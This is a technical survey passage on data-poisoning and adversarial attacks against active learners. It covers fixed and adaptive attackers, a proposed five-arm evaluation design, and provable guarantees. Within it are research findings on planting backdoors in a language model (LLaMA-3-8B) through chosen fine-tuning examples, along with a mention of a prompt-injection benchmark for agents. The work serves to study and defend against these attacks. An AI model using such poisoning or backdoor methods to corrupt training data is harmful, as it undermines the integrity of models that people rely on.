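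A tester can instead alter the pool once and let the learner run, as Müller and Böttinger did. This test includes the selection step, so it can directly measure changed selections and wasted labels. It can't show what an attacker would do after seeing the retrained model. If the original perturbations stop working as the model retrains, the learner may appear to have become resistant even though updated perturbations might still work.

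A test can also understate the risk if the tester doesn't try hard enough to find a strong attack. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Zhi and colleagues altered 0.5% of the pool. When they only added the trigger to uncertain images, an entropy-based learner selected 29.1% of the poisoned images, and the backdoor's success rate was 29.7%. When they also optimised the images for uncertainty, those figures rose to 89.4% and 43.7%.

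*Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) found a much wider range for backdoors planted in a language model, LLaMA-3-8B, through its fine-tuning data. Testers usually draw the poisoned examples at random from a set of candidates. With the model, trigger and number of poisoned examples unchanged, the success rate ranged from 3% to 80% across three tasks, depending only on which examples the attacker used.

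Choosing the best individual examples doesn't guarantee a strong set, because examples that are effective separately may be redundant together. Muhamed and colleagues trained a second model to predict the strength of whole sets, using the results of a few hundred fine-tuning runs. They used it to rank millions of sets, then tested a shortlist by fine-tuning on each. On average, their method beat the best alternative that scores examples separately by 30 percentage points. The attacker does all of this before the victim trains, so the attack is still fixed.

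An attack's average success rate understates the danger to the most vulnerable photographs and overstates the attack's power over the most resistant ones. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes, trying to make the model assign each one to each of the nine other classes. They poisoned 1% of the training data with correctly labelled images and repeated every attack eight times. The average success rate was 78.9%, but 58.7% of the 900 attacks worked all eight times and 17.4% worked less than 40% of the time.

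A weak fixed attack is also a poor baseline for studying adaptation. If the tester compares randomly chosen fixed poison with carefully optimised adaptive poison, the difference in results mostly reflects the effort spent on optimisation.

### The same attack method in every round

Fajri and colleagues call an attack static when it uses PGD in every round, and give Guo and colleagues' adversarial training as an example. The term is misleading because PGD's perturbations still change with the model.

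Using one attack method and one budget throughout makes scores from different rounds comparable, which a rotating schedule does not. If the tester attacks the test images after every round, the results show how quickly the learner gains robustness to that method.

Static tests keep the pool clean, so they do not show what would happen if the attacker could alter images in it. No altered image is ranked for labeling, so the tests cannot detect an attack that works by changing the ranking. A good score against PGD also does not show how the model would perform against a different kind of perturbation.

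### A proposed adaptive test

Measuring the value of adaptation requires an experiment that nobody appears to have run on an active learner. The design below is a proposal, not an established benchmark. It has five arms:

| Arm | What happens to the pool | What it adds to the previous arm |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Nothing | |
| Random noise | The tester adds random changes of the same size as the attack | Ordinary damage to the images |
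| Fixed attack | The attacker computes perturbations once, from the starting model | Perturbations aimed at a model |
| Replay | The tester applies perturbations recorded during an adaptive attack on another learner, round by round | Perturbations that change over time |
| Live adaptive attack | The attacker recomputes perturbations from this learner's current model before each selection | A response to this learner's updates |

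Let $N$ be the number of labels the learner needs to reach a chosen accuracy. The total delay then splits into four parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
N_{\text{live}}-N_{\text{none}} ={}& (N_{\text{noise}}-N_{\text{none}}) + (N_{\text{fixed}}-N_{\text{noise}})\\
&+ (N_{\text{replay}}-N_{\text{fixed}}) + (N_{\text{live}}-N_{\text{replay}}).
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose the five arms need 4,000, 4,100, 5,000, 5,200 and 6,500 labels. The learner needs 1,500 more labels under the live attack than under the fixed one, but 200 of those are due to perturbations that change over time without responding to this learner. The other 1,300, the difference between the live and replay arms, measure the effect of adaptation.

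The idea for the replay arm comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of programs on Atari games. One program played, and the other trained on the same data in the same order without influencing it. The passive program usually did much worse. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) uses a similar pairing, with two programs that differ only in their starting parameters. A replay would restrict an active learner less, because the learner would still choose which altered images to label.

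The two learners should start from the same parameters and labelled images. Otherwise the replay could fail in round 1, as Zhi and colleagues' images did on other networks, and the comparison would partly measure the effect of access to the starting model. Ostrovski and colleagues also tested pairs that had identical parameters when the comparison began.

After that common start, the learners need different random seeds for training, for example to shuffle the examples differently. With identical seeds, the replay would reproduce the recorded run. The recording should also include new perturbations for images that the first learner has already labelled, because the second learner may not have selected those images yet.

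### Giving each attacker the same resources

All the attacks should alter the same inputs, with the perturbation budget measured from the originals, and target a learner with the same number of labels. They should also get the same total computing time. If the live attacker runs 50 PGD steps in each of ten rounds, the fixed attacker should get 500 steps, perhaps divided among ten random starting points.

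Both attackers should know the acquisition function and any defence, because a defence can look stronger when tested against an attacker who doesn't know about it. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) reports tests of whether an attacker can tell which data a tokenizer, the part of a language model that splits text into pieces, was trained on. One defence reduced the score of an attacker who didn't know about it to 0.548, where 0.5 is guessing, but an attacker who knew about it scored 0.694.

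Many published tests lack even this kind of adaptation, in which the attacker responds to a defence rather than to the learner's updates. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors and found that about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. The papers largely omitted clean-label attacks, which are the natural kind to use against an active learner's pool.

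The live attack may sometimes do less damage than the fixed one, as happened with some defences in *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads. This does not prove that the defence is robust, since a real attacker could use whichever attack works better. An active learning test should report the more damaging of the two attacks as its estimate of risk, and the difference between live and replay as its estimate of adaptation. The tester should choose the stronger attack on separate runs from those used to estimate risk, because picking the worst of several noisy results exaggerates the damage.

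### What to measure in each round

The basic measurement is clean accuracy after each round, plotted against the number of labels. An average over the whole curve can hide an early delay in learning. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (2025) cites evidence that most of the benefit of active learning comes in the early rounds, and describes studies that divide the curve into parts for this reason.

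The number of labels needed to reach a target accuracy is easier to interpret. Kath and colleagues' speed-up factor estimates a similar quantity by comparing the values of $b$ in two fitted curves. In the earlier example, the ratio of the attacked learner's $b$ to the clean learner's is 2, so the attack doubles the number of labels needed to reach any target. But the method assumes that accuracy rises every round and that all learners are equally accurate once the entire pool is labelled. A poisoned pool can violate both assumptions, so reading the number from the measured curve is safer. If a learner never reaches the target, the tester should report that it needed more labels than the budget allowed, rather than omit the run.

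An adaptive test needs to measure both the share of altered inputs that the learner selects and the share of the labeling budget that they use up, because the attacker may alter only a few inputs. Zhi and colleagues report the first measure for poisoned images. If the learner selects 90 of 100 poisoned images and has a budget of 1,000 labels, the first share is 90% but the second is only 9%.

Neither figure is useful when the attacker alters the whole pool, because every selected image is then altered. The tester can instead compare the selections with those of the unattacked learner, using the Jaccard coefficient:

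$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

*To Softmax, or not to Softmax* (2022) uses the Jaccard coefficient to compare the examples that different selection methods choose. Two batches of 100 images with 60 in common have a coefficient of $60/140 \approx 0.43$. Ordinary randomness in training also changes selections, so the tester needs the overlap between pairs of unattacked runs as a baseline.

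To separate the causes of the damage, the tester can have the current model rank both the original pool and the altered one before each labelling step. Any difference between the two resulting batches comes from the current perturbations, whereas a comparison with the unattacked learner also includes the effects of earlier rounds.

At the end of the test, the tester can replace the altered images in the labelled set with their originals and retrain. If accuracy stays low, the attack worked by making the learner choose poor examples. If accuracy recovers, the perturbations themselves misled the training.

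### Repetitions and cost

Active learning results vary so much between runs that using only a few can reverse a conclusion. *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* (2024) reports 100 runs of margin sampling on one dataset. Averages over small groups of these runs sometimes made the method look worse than random selection and sometimes much better. With groups of 50, the averages were close to the true value.

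Pairing the arms can reduce this noise. *Towards Comparable Active Learning* (2023) recommends separate random seeds for the selection algorithm, for splitting and batching the data, and for the model. With a single shared seed, an attack that drew random numbers would also change the order of the training examples, so part of the difference between the arms would be due to chance.

The number of paired seeds limits what a statistical test can show. Alqithami points out that with six pairs, an exact sign-flip test cannot give a two-sided p-value below $2/2^6 \approx 0.031$. With two or more comparisons, the Holm correction requires the smallest p-value to be 0.025 or less, so no result could be significant. With ten pairs, the minimum is about 0.002.

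The live runs can also supply the recordings for replay. The tester could attack two learners from each of 25 starting models, then replay each learner's recorded attack on the other. This would give 50 runs per arm, but only 25 independent starting points. If each run took roughly 5,100 seconds to train, as in Alqithami's study, five arms would take about 15 days on one graphics processor, not counting selection or the attacks.

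### Where static tests are enough

Testing a finished model takes much less computing time than an adaptive test. AutoAttack took about 800 seconds per model in Alqithami's study, or 16% of the training time. Different laboratories can run it with the same settings and compare their scores. Researchers can also easily share a poisoned pool by publishing the altered files. A live attack produces different data for every learner, so another laboratory can reproduce the procedure more easily than the exact test.

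A static test can also match the real threat. Suppose a hospital copies its archive of scans to a closed system before learning begins, and checks before every round that no file has changed. Someone may have altered the scans beforehand, but they can't respond to the model's updates. A pool poisoned in advance is the right test, provided the test's attacker works as hard as a real one might, including by simulating the learner's rounds. If the hospital trusts the archive and worries only about altered scans after deployment, robust accuracy is the relevant measure. A spam filter that adds new messages to its pool every day has neither a fixed pool nor a trusted one.

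*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) questions whether attacks and defences are judged fairly. An attack can count as a success if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, but researchers expect a defence to work across many models, datasets and attackers. Requiring five arms and 50 repetitions for every new learner would add to that imbalance. It would be reasonable to start with the less demanding fixed-pool tests, since failing them is enough to show that a learner needs work.

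A defence that passes a harder test still needs to be tested against easier attacks. Abad and colleagues warn that a defence against sophisticated attacks may fail against simple ones. In one of their experiments, BadNets, an old attack that usually relies on a small visible patch, succeeded 93.8% of the time despite the defence.

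## What can be guaranteed against an adaptive attacker

A mathematical guarantee covers every attacker who stays within stated limits, as long as its assumptions hold, whereas a test covers only the attackers that someone tried. The guarantees closest to active learning make different assumptions about what the attacker can see and change, and "adaptive" has different meanings across them.

### Seeing the data before altering it

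Suppose an attacker may alter 1% of a training set. In statistics, an oblivious attacker must choose the alterations before the data is collected, while an adaptive attacker sees the whole training set first.

Seeing the data can help an attacker greatly. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an algorithm that counts heads in a series of coin tosses and accepts if the number is a multiple of 100. An attacker who sees the tosses can force either answer by changing a few of them, while one who can only bias the coin beforehand barely affects the result.

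Blanc and Valiant (2026) prove in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* that a learner can remove this advantage. If a procedure needs $n$ examples, the learner collects a larger number $m$, lets the attacker alter them, and runs the procedure on $n$ of them drawn at random. In the coin example, the attacker can control the number of heads among all $m$ tosses, but not among the $n$ that the learner draws. The result holds for any procedure and for many kinds of tampering, including adding, removing and replacing examples.

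The proof has to deal with attacks that no single oblivious attack can copy exactly. Suppose the coin is fair and the attacker may change half the tosses. After seeing them, the attacker can turn them all into heads or all into tails, whichever needs fewer changes. No single biased coin would produce this data, but a random choice between a two-headed and a two-tailed coin would. Blanc and Valiant show that, after the random draw, every adaptive attack looks almost like a random choice among oblivious ones, so at least one of those must work nearly as well for the attacker.

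The sample size in the theorem is

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{n^4 (\ln k)^2}{\varepsilon^4}\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of versions of an example that the attacker can produce, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest remaining difference in the attacker's chance of success. For a CIFAR-10 photograph and a budget of 8 brightness levels, each of the 3,072 colour values has up to 17 possible settings, so $\ln k$ is about 8,700. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the expression comes to about $8 \times 10^{23}$ images, ignoring the constant. The formula is only an upper bound, but Blanc and Valiant also prove that some tasks need polynomially more data against an adaptive attacker.

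Blanc and colleagues had already proposed random subsampling and conjectured that it would work in general. They proved that it works against attackers who only add examples. They also showed that statistical query algorithms, which use only estimated averages over the data, resist adaptive attackers without subsampling.

### Why this does not settle active learning

The theorem could apply to an active learner whose pool the attacker altered once. Selection, labelling and retraining would together count as the procedure, and the random subsample would serve as its pool. In active learning terms, this attacker is fixed, even if they studied the pool carefully before altering it.

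The theorem does not cover an attacker who returns after each retraining, because the random draw has to come after the attacker's last change. Blanc and colleagues point out that attackers who respond to an algorithm's earlier behaviour are adaptive in a notably different sense.

The theorem also guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as it would against an oblivious attacker, which may be badly. Müller and Böttinger's feature-collision attack, for example, hardly depends on what else is in the pool. If 1% of the pool is altered, about 1% of the subsample will be too, and an entropy-based learner could still select every altered input in it.

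### Predictions with a certificate

*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* describes a learner that gives a tolerance $\eta$ with each prediction. The prediction is guaranteed to be correct if the attacker changed at most a fraction $\eta$ of the training data and at least one of the classifiers the learner considers labels all clean data correctly. The guarantee holds even if the attacker changes inputs as well as labels and directs the whole attack at a single test input.

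Earlier certificates only showed that the attacker couldn't have changed the prediction. A classifier that labels every input "minus" would meet that standard, even on inputs it labels incorrectly.

To certify a prediction, the learner keeps every classifier that makes at most $\eta m$ mistakes on the $m$ training examples. The true classifier can be wrong only on examples that the attacker changed, and the attacker can change at most $\eta m$ of them, so the true classifier is always kept. If all the kept classifiers agree on an input, their answer must be right, and the learner certifies it. If they disagree, the learner issues no certificate.

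Suppose 1,000 training points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true boundary is at 0.5, and the attacker may change 10 points ($\eta = 1\%$). Any classifier the learner hasn't ruled out can disagree with the true one on at most 20 of the original points, 10 that the attacker changed and 10 that the learner tolerates as mistakes. The possible boundaries therefore run from about 0.48 to 0.52, and the learner can certify about 96% of inputs. A learner that never issues a false certificate can't guarantee more, because if the attacker relabels 10 of the 20 points between 0.50 and 0.52, the data fit a boundary at 0.50 and one at 0.52 equally well.

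The active version goes through the pool in order and requests a label only where the remaining classifiers disagree. In the worst case, the attacker knows which labels it will request and makes the first $\eta m$ of them false. In the example, the learner can't rule out any classifier during the first 10 answers, because even one that got all 10 wrong would still be within the allowance. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total number of labels is at most about

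$$\theta\eta m + \theta d.$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. The disagreement coefficient $\theta$ measures how quickly the area of disagreement grows as classifiers move away from the true one. For a boundary on a line, $d = 1$ and $\theta = 2$, so the formula gives 22 labels instead of 1,000. If the attacker could change 10% of the points, the formula would give 202 labels.

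This guarantee holds even if the attacker chooses what to corrupt while watching the learner's requests, so it comes close to covering an attacker who adapts between rounds. But it assumes a limit on how many examples the attacker changes, while a perturbation budget limits the size of each change. The attacker that Fajri and colleagues describe slightly alters every example in the pool, so $\eta$ is 100% and no area is guaranteed.

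If the true classifier labels the altered inputs correctly, it always remains among the candidates, so a clean-label attacker can't cause a false certificate, however many inputs they alter. They can only waste labels and reduce the number of predictions the learner can certify.

### Learners that may decline to answer

In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) study a stream of examples into which an attacker can insert any number of others. All labels are correct, even those of inserted examples. The learner predicts or abstains on each example, then sees its label, but is not told which examples were inserted. It is penalized for every wrong prediction and for abstaining on a clean example, but not for abstaining on an inserted one.

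A boundary on a line shows why abstaining helps. After a few labels, the learner knows that the boundary lies in the gap between the highest negative point and the lowest positive one. An attacker can keep inserting points in this gap, where the learner can only guess. A learner that abstains inside the gap and predicts outside it never makes a mistake.

The learner also rarely abstains on clean examples. The $i$-th clean example can fall in the gap only if it is closer to the boundary than every earlier clean example on its side, which has probability at most $2/i$. Over 10,000 clean examples, the learner therefore abstains fewer than 20 times on average. The attacker can't increase this number, because correctly labelled insertions only narrow the gap.

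Other types of classifier are harder to protect. The strongest results come from Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*. For a stream of length $T$ and VC dimension $d$, they are:

| Does the learner know the clean distribution? | When the attacker chooses insertions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | During learning, after seeing past examples and decisions | Mistakes of order $d \log T$, and at most two clean abstentions on average |
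| No | Before learning | Mistakes and clean abstentions of order $\sqrt{dT}$ |
| No | During learning | Similar growth with $T$, but only for some types of classifier, including linear ones, and with much larger factors |

Goel and colleagues gave the first guarantee for a known distribution. For an unknown distribution, *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gives the first guarantee that covers every class with a finite VC dimension, but it holds only against insertions chosen in advance. The paper leaves open whether a similar guarantee is possible for all these classes when the attacker adapts to the learner.

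The proof for an unknown distribution fails against an adaptive attacker because it relies on reordering the clean examples while the attacker's insertions stay the same. When the attacker fixes the insertions beforehand, this reordering shows that the latest clean example is no more likely to cause an abstention than any earlier one. But an attacker who reacts to what has arrived would have made different insertions under a different order, so the comparison no longer holds.

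*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025), a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, corrects errors in Goel and colleagues' arguments and extends their approach to noisy labels for a boundary on an interval. With noise, a single label no longer rules out a classifier, so the learner has to decide how much evidence is enough to do so. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) also studies abstention without assuming that a perfect classifier exists.

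These results leave out the cost of labelling. When an active learner is uncertain, it asks an annotator, who has to be paid whether the input is clean or inserted. In the example with a boundary on a line, an attacker could keep inserting points in the gap until the labelling budget ran out, and the abstaining learner would still have made no errors under the theory's definition.

### False labels on clean inputs

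*Corruption Robust Active Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) studies an attacker who corrupts labels but can't change the inputs, the reverse of clean-label poisoning. Inputs arrive in a stream, and the learner decides whether to request the label for each one. The attacker fixes the corruption before learning starts, and the paper leaves adaptive attackers to future work.

A standard active learner permanently eliminates classifiers that make too many mistakes and requests labels only where the rest disagree. A run of false labels at the start can eliminate the best classifier. The learner may never recover, because it no longer requests labels where the remaining classifiers agree on the wrong answer. A learner that receives every label would recover as true labels accumulated.

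Chen and colleagues' algorithm, CALruption, never eliminates a classifier. It sets the probability of requesting each label according to how much worse each classifier appears to be than the best one. If it receives a label it was unlikely to request, it gives that label more weight. It needs roughly one extra label for each corrupted one, ignoring logarithms.

With enough data, the final classifier's error exceeds the best possible by at most

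$$\varepsilon + \frac{24\,C}{n},$$

where $C$ is the amount of corruption, $n$ is the number of inputs and $\varepsilon$ is the target accuracy. If 0.5% of the labels are false, the second term allows up to 12 percentage points of extra error.

### What randomness buys

Three of these results use random choices that the attacker can't foresee, but for different purposes:

| Result | What the learner chooses at random | Benefit | Cost |
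|---|---|---|---|
| Blanc and Valiant | Which examples to use | Seeing the data no longer helps the attacker much | A much larger sample |
| *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, second active version | Which pool inputs to consider | The number of labels no longer grows with the pool | A smaller guaranteed area, and a small chance of failure |
| Chen and colleagues | Whether to request a label | The learner can recover from early false labels | Extra labels and more unlabelled data |

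In the second row, the attacker corrupts the pool without knowing the learner's random choices. For the boundary on a line with 1% corruption, the guaranteed area falls from 96% to about 90%, before allowing for sampling error. The label savings can also be small, since with the smallest pool the theorem allows, both active versions need about the same number of labels, apart from logarithmic factors.

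A guarantee doesn't always require the learner to make random choices. Blanchard and colleagues' algorithm for a known distribution makes none, so an attacker can predict what it will do with any input. Its guarantee still holds because the attacker can't predict the next clean example. A closed pool doesn't offer this protection, because an attacker with access to the pool can see every input in advance.

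An active learner could adapt the subsampling idea by ranking only a random part of the pool in each round. If the 100 altered images in the earlier pool of 10,000 rank highest and the learner labels 100 images per round, ranking a fresh random sample of 1,000 each time cuts the number of altered images in the first batch from 100 to about 10. After ten rounds, however, the learner will have selected about 67 altered images, compared with 10 under purely random selection. An adaptive attacker would also have had nine chances to improve the images not yet selected. David Miller and colleagues' mixed selection has a similar limitation, because some queries still go to the most uncertain input.

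### The distance to neural networks

The certified learner must check whether any suitable classifiers disagree about a test input's label. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* describes a way to do this for learning without label selection. For each of the two possible labels, the learner finds the classifier that makes the fewest training mistakes while giving the test input that label. It then compares the two mistake counts. A neural network large enough to memorise its training set could probably fit either label without any mistakes, in which case the learner could not certify a prediction.

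Simple classifiers also become difficult when inputs have many features. For a linear classifier and inputs spread uniformly over a ball in $d$ dimensions, the share that the learner can't certify is at most

$$\pi\sqrt{d}\,(2\eta+\epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ allows for sampling error. With nine dimensions, 1% corruption and $\epsilon = 0.1\%$, this is 19.8%, so the learner certifies at least 80% of inputs. With the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 photograph, the same formula guarantees 80% only if the attacker changes no more than about 28 images in 50,000, even with no sampling error. Real photographs are not spread uniformly over a ball, so the formula shows the scale of the problem, not the actual coverage.

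The other bounds grow quickly too. For linear classifiers in $p$ dimensions, Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee against insertions that react to the learner contains a factor of $p^5$, which is about $3 \times 10^{17}$ for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Chen and colleagues' bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of classifiers, but its constants are large. With 1,000 candidate classifiers, the theorem requires more than a billion unlabelled inputs to reach $\varepsilon = 0.1$ with 95% confidence. The algorithm is also computationally inefficient. Better proofs could reduce these numbers, so the bounds don't show that the algorithms would perform badly in practice.

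A learner with a frozen feature extractor and a one-layer head is closer to the theory, because only a linear classifier is trained. But a linear classifier may be unable to fit the correct labels of Müller and Böttinger's colliding images, which would violate the abstention results' assumption that one classifier is always right. The certified learner could treat the poisoned images as corrupted data. But the poisoned images made up about 1.3% of the pool in the CIFAR-10 experiment, and at that level the formula for a uniform ball gives no guarantee with more than about 150 features.
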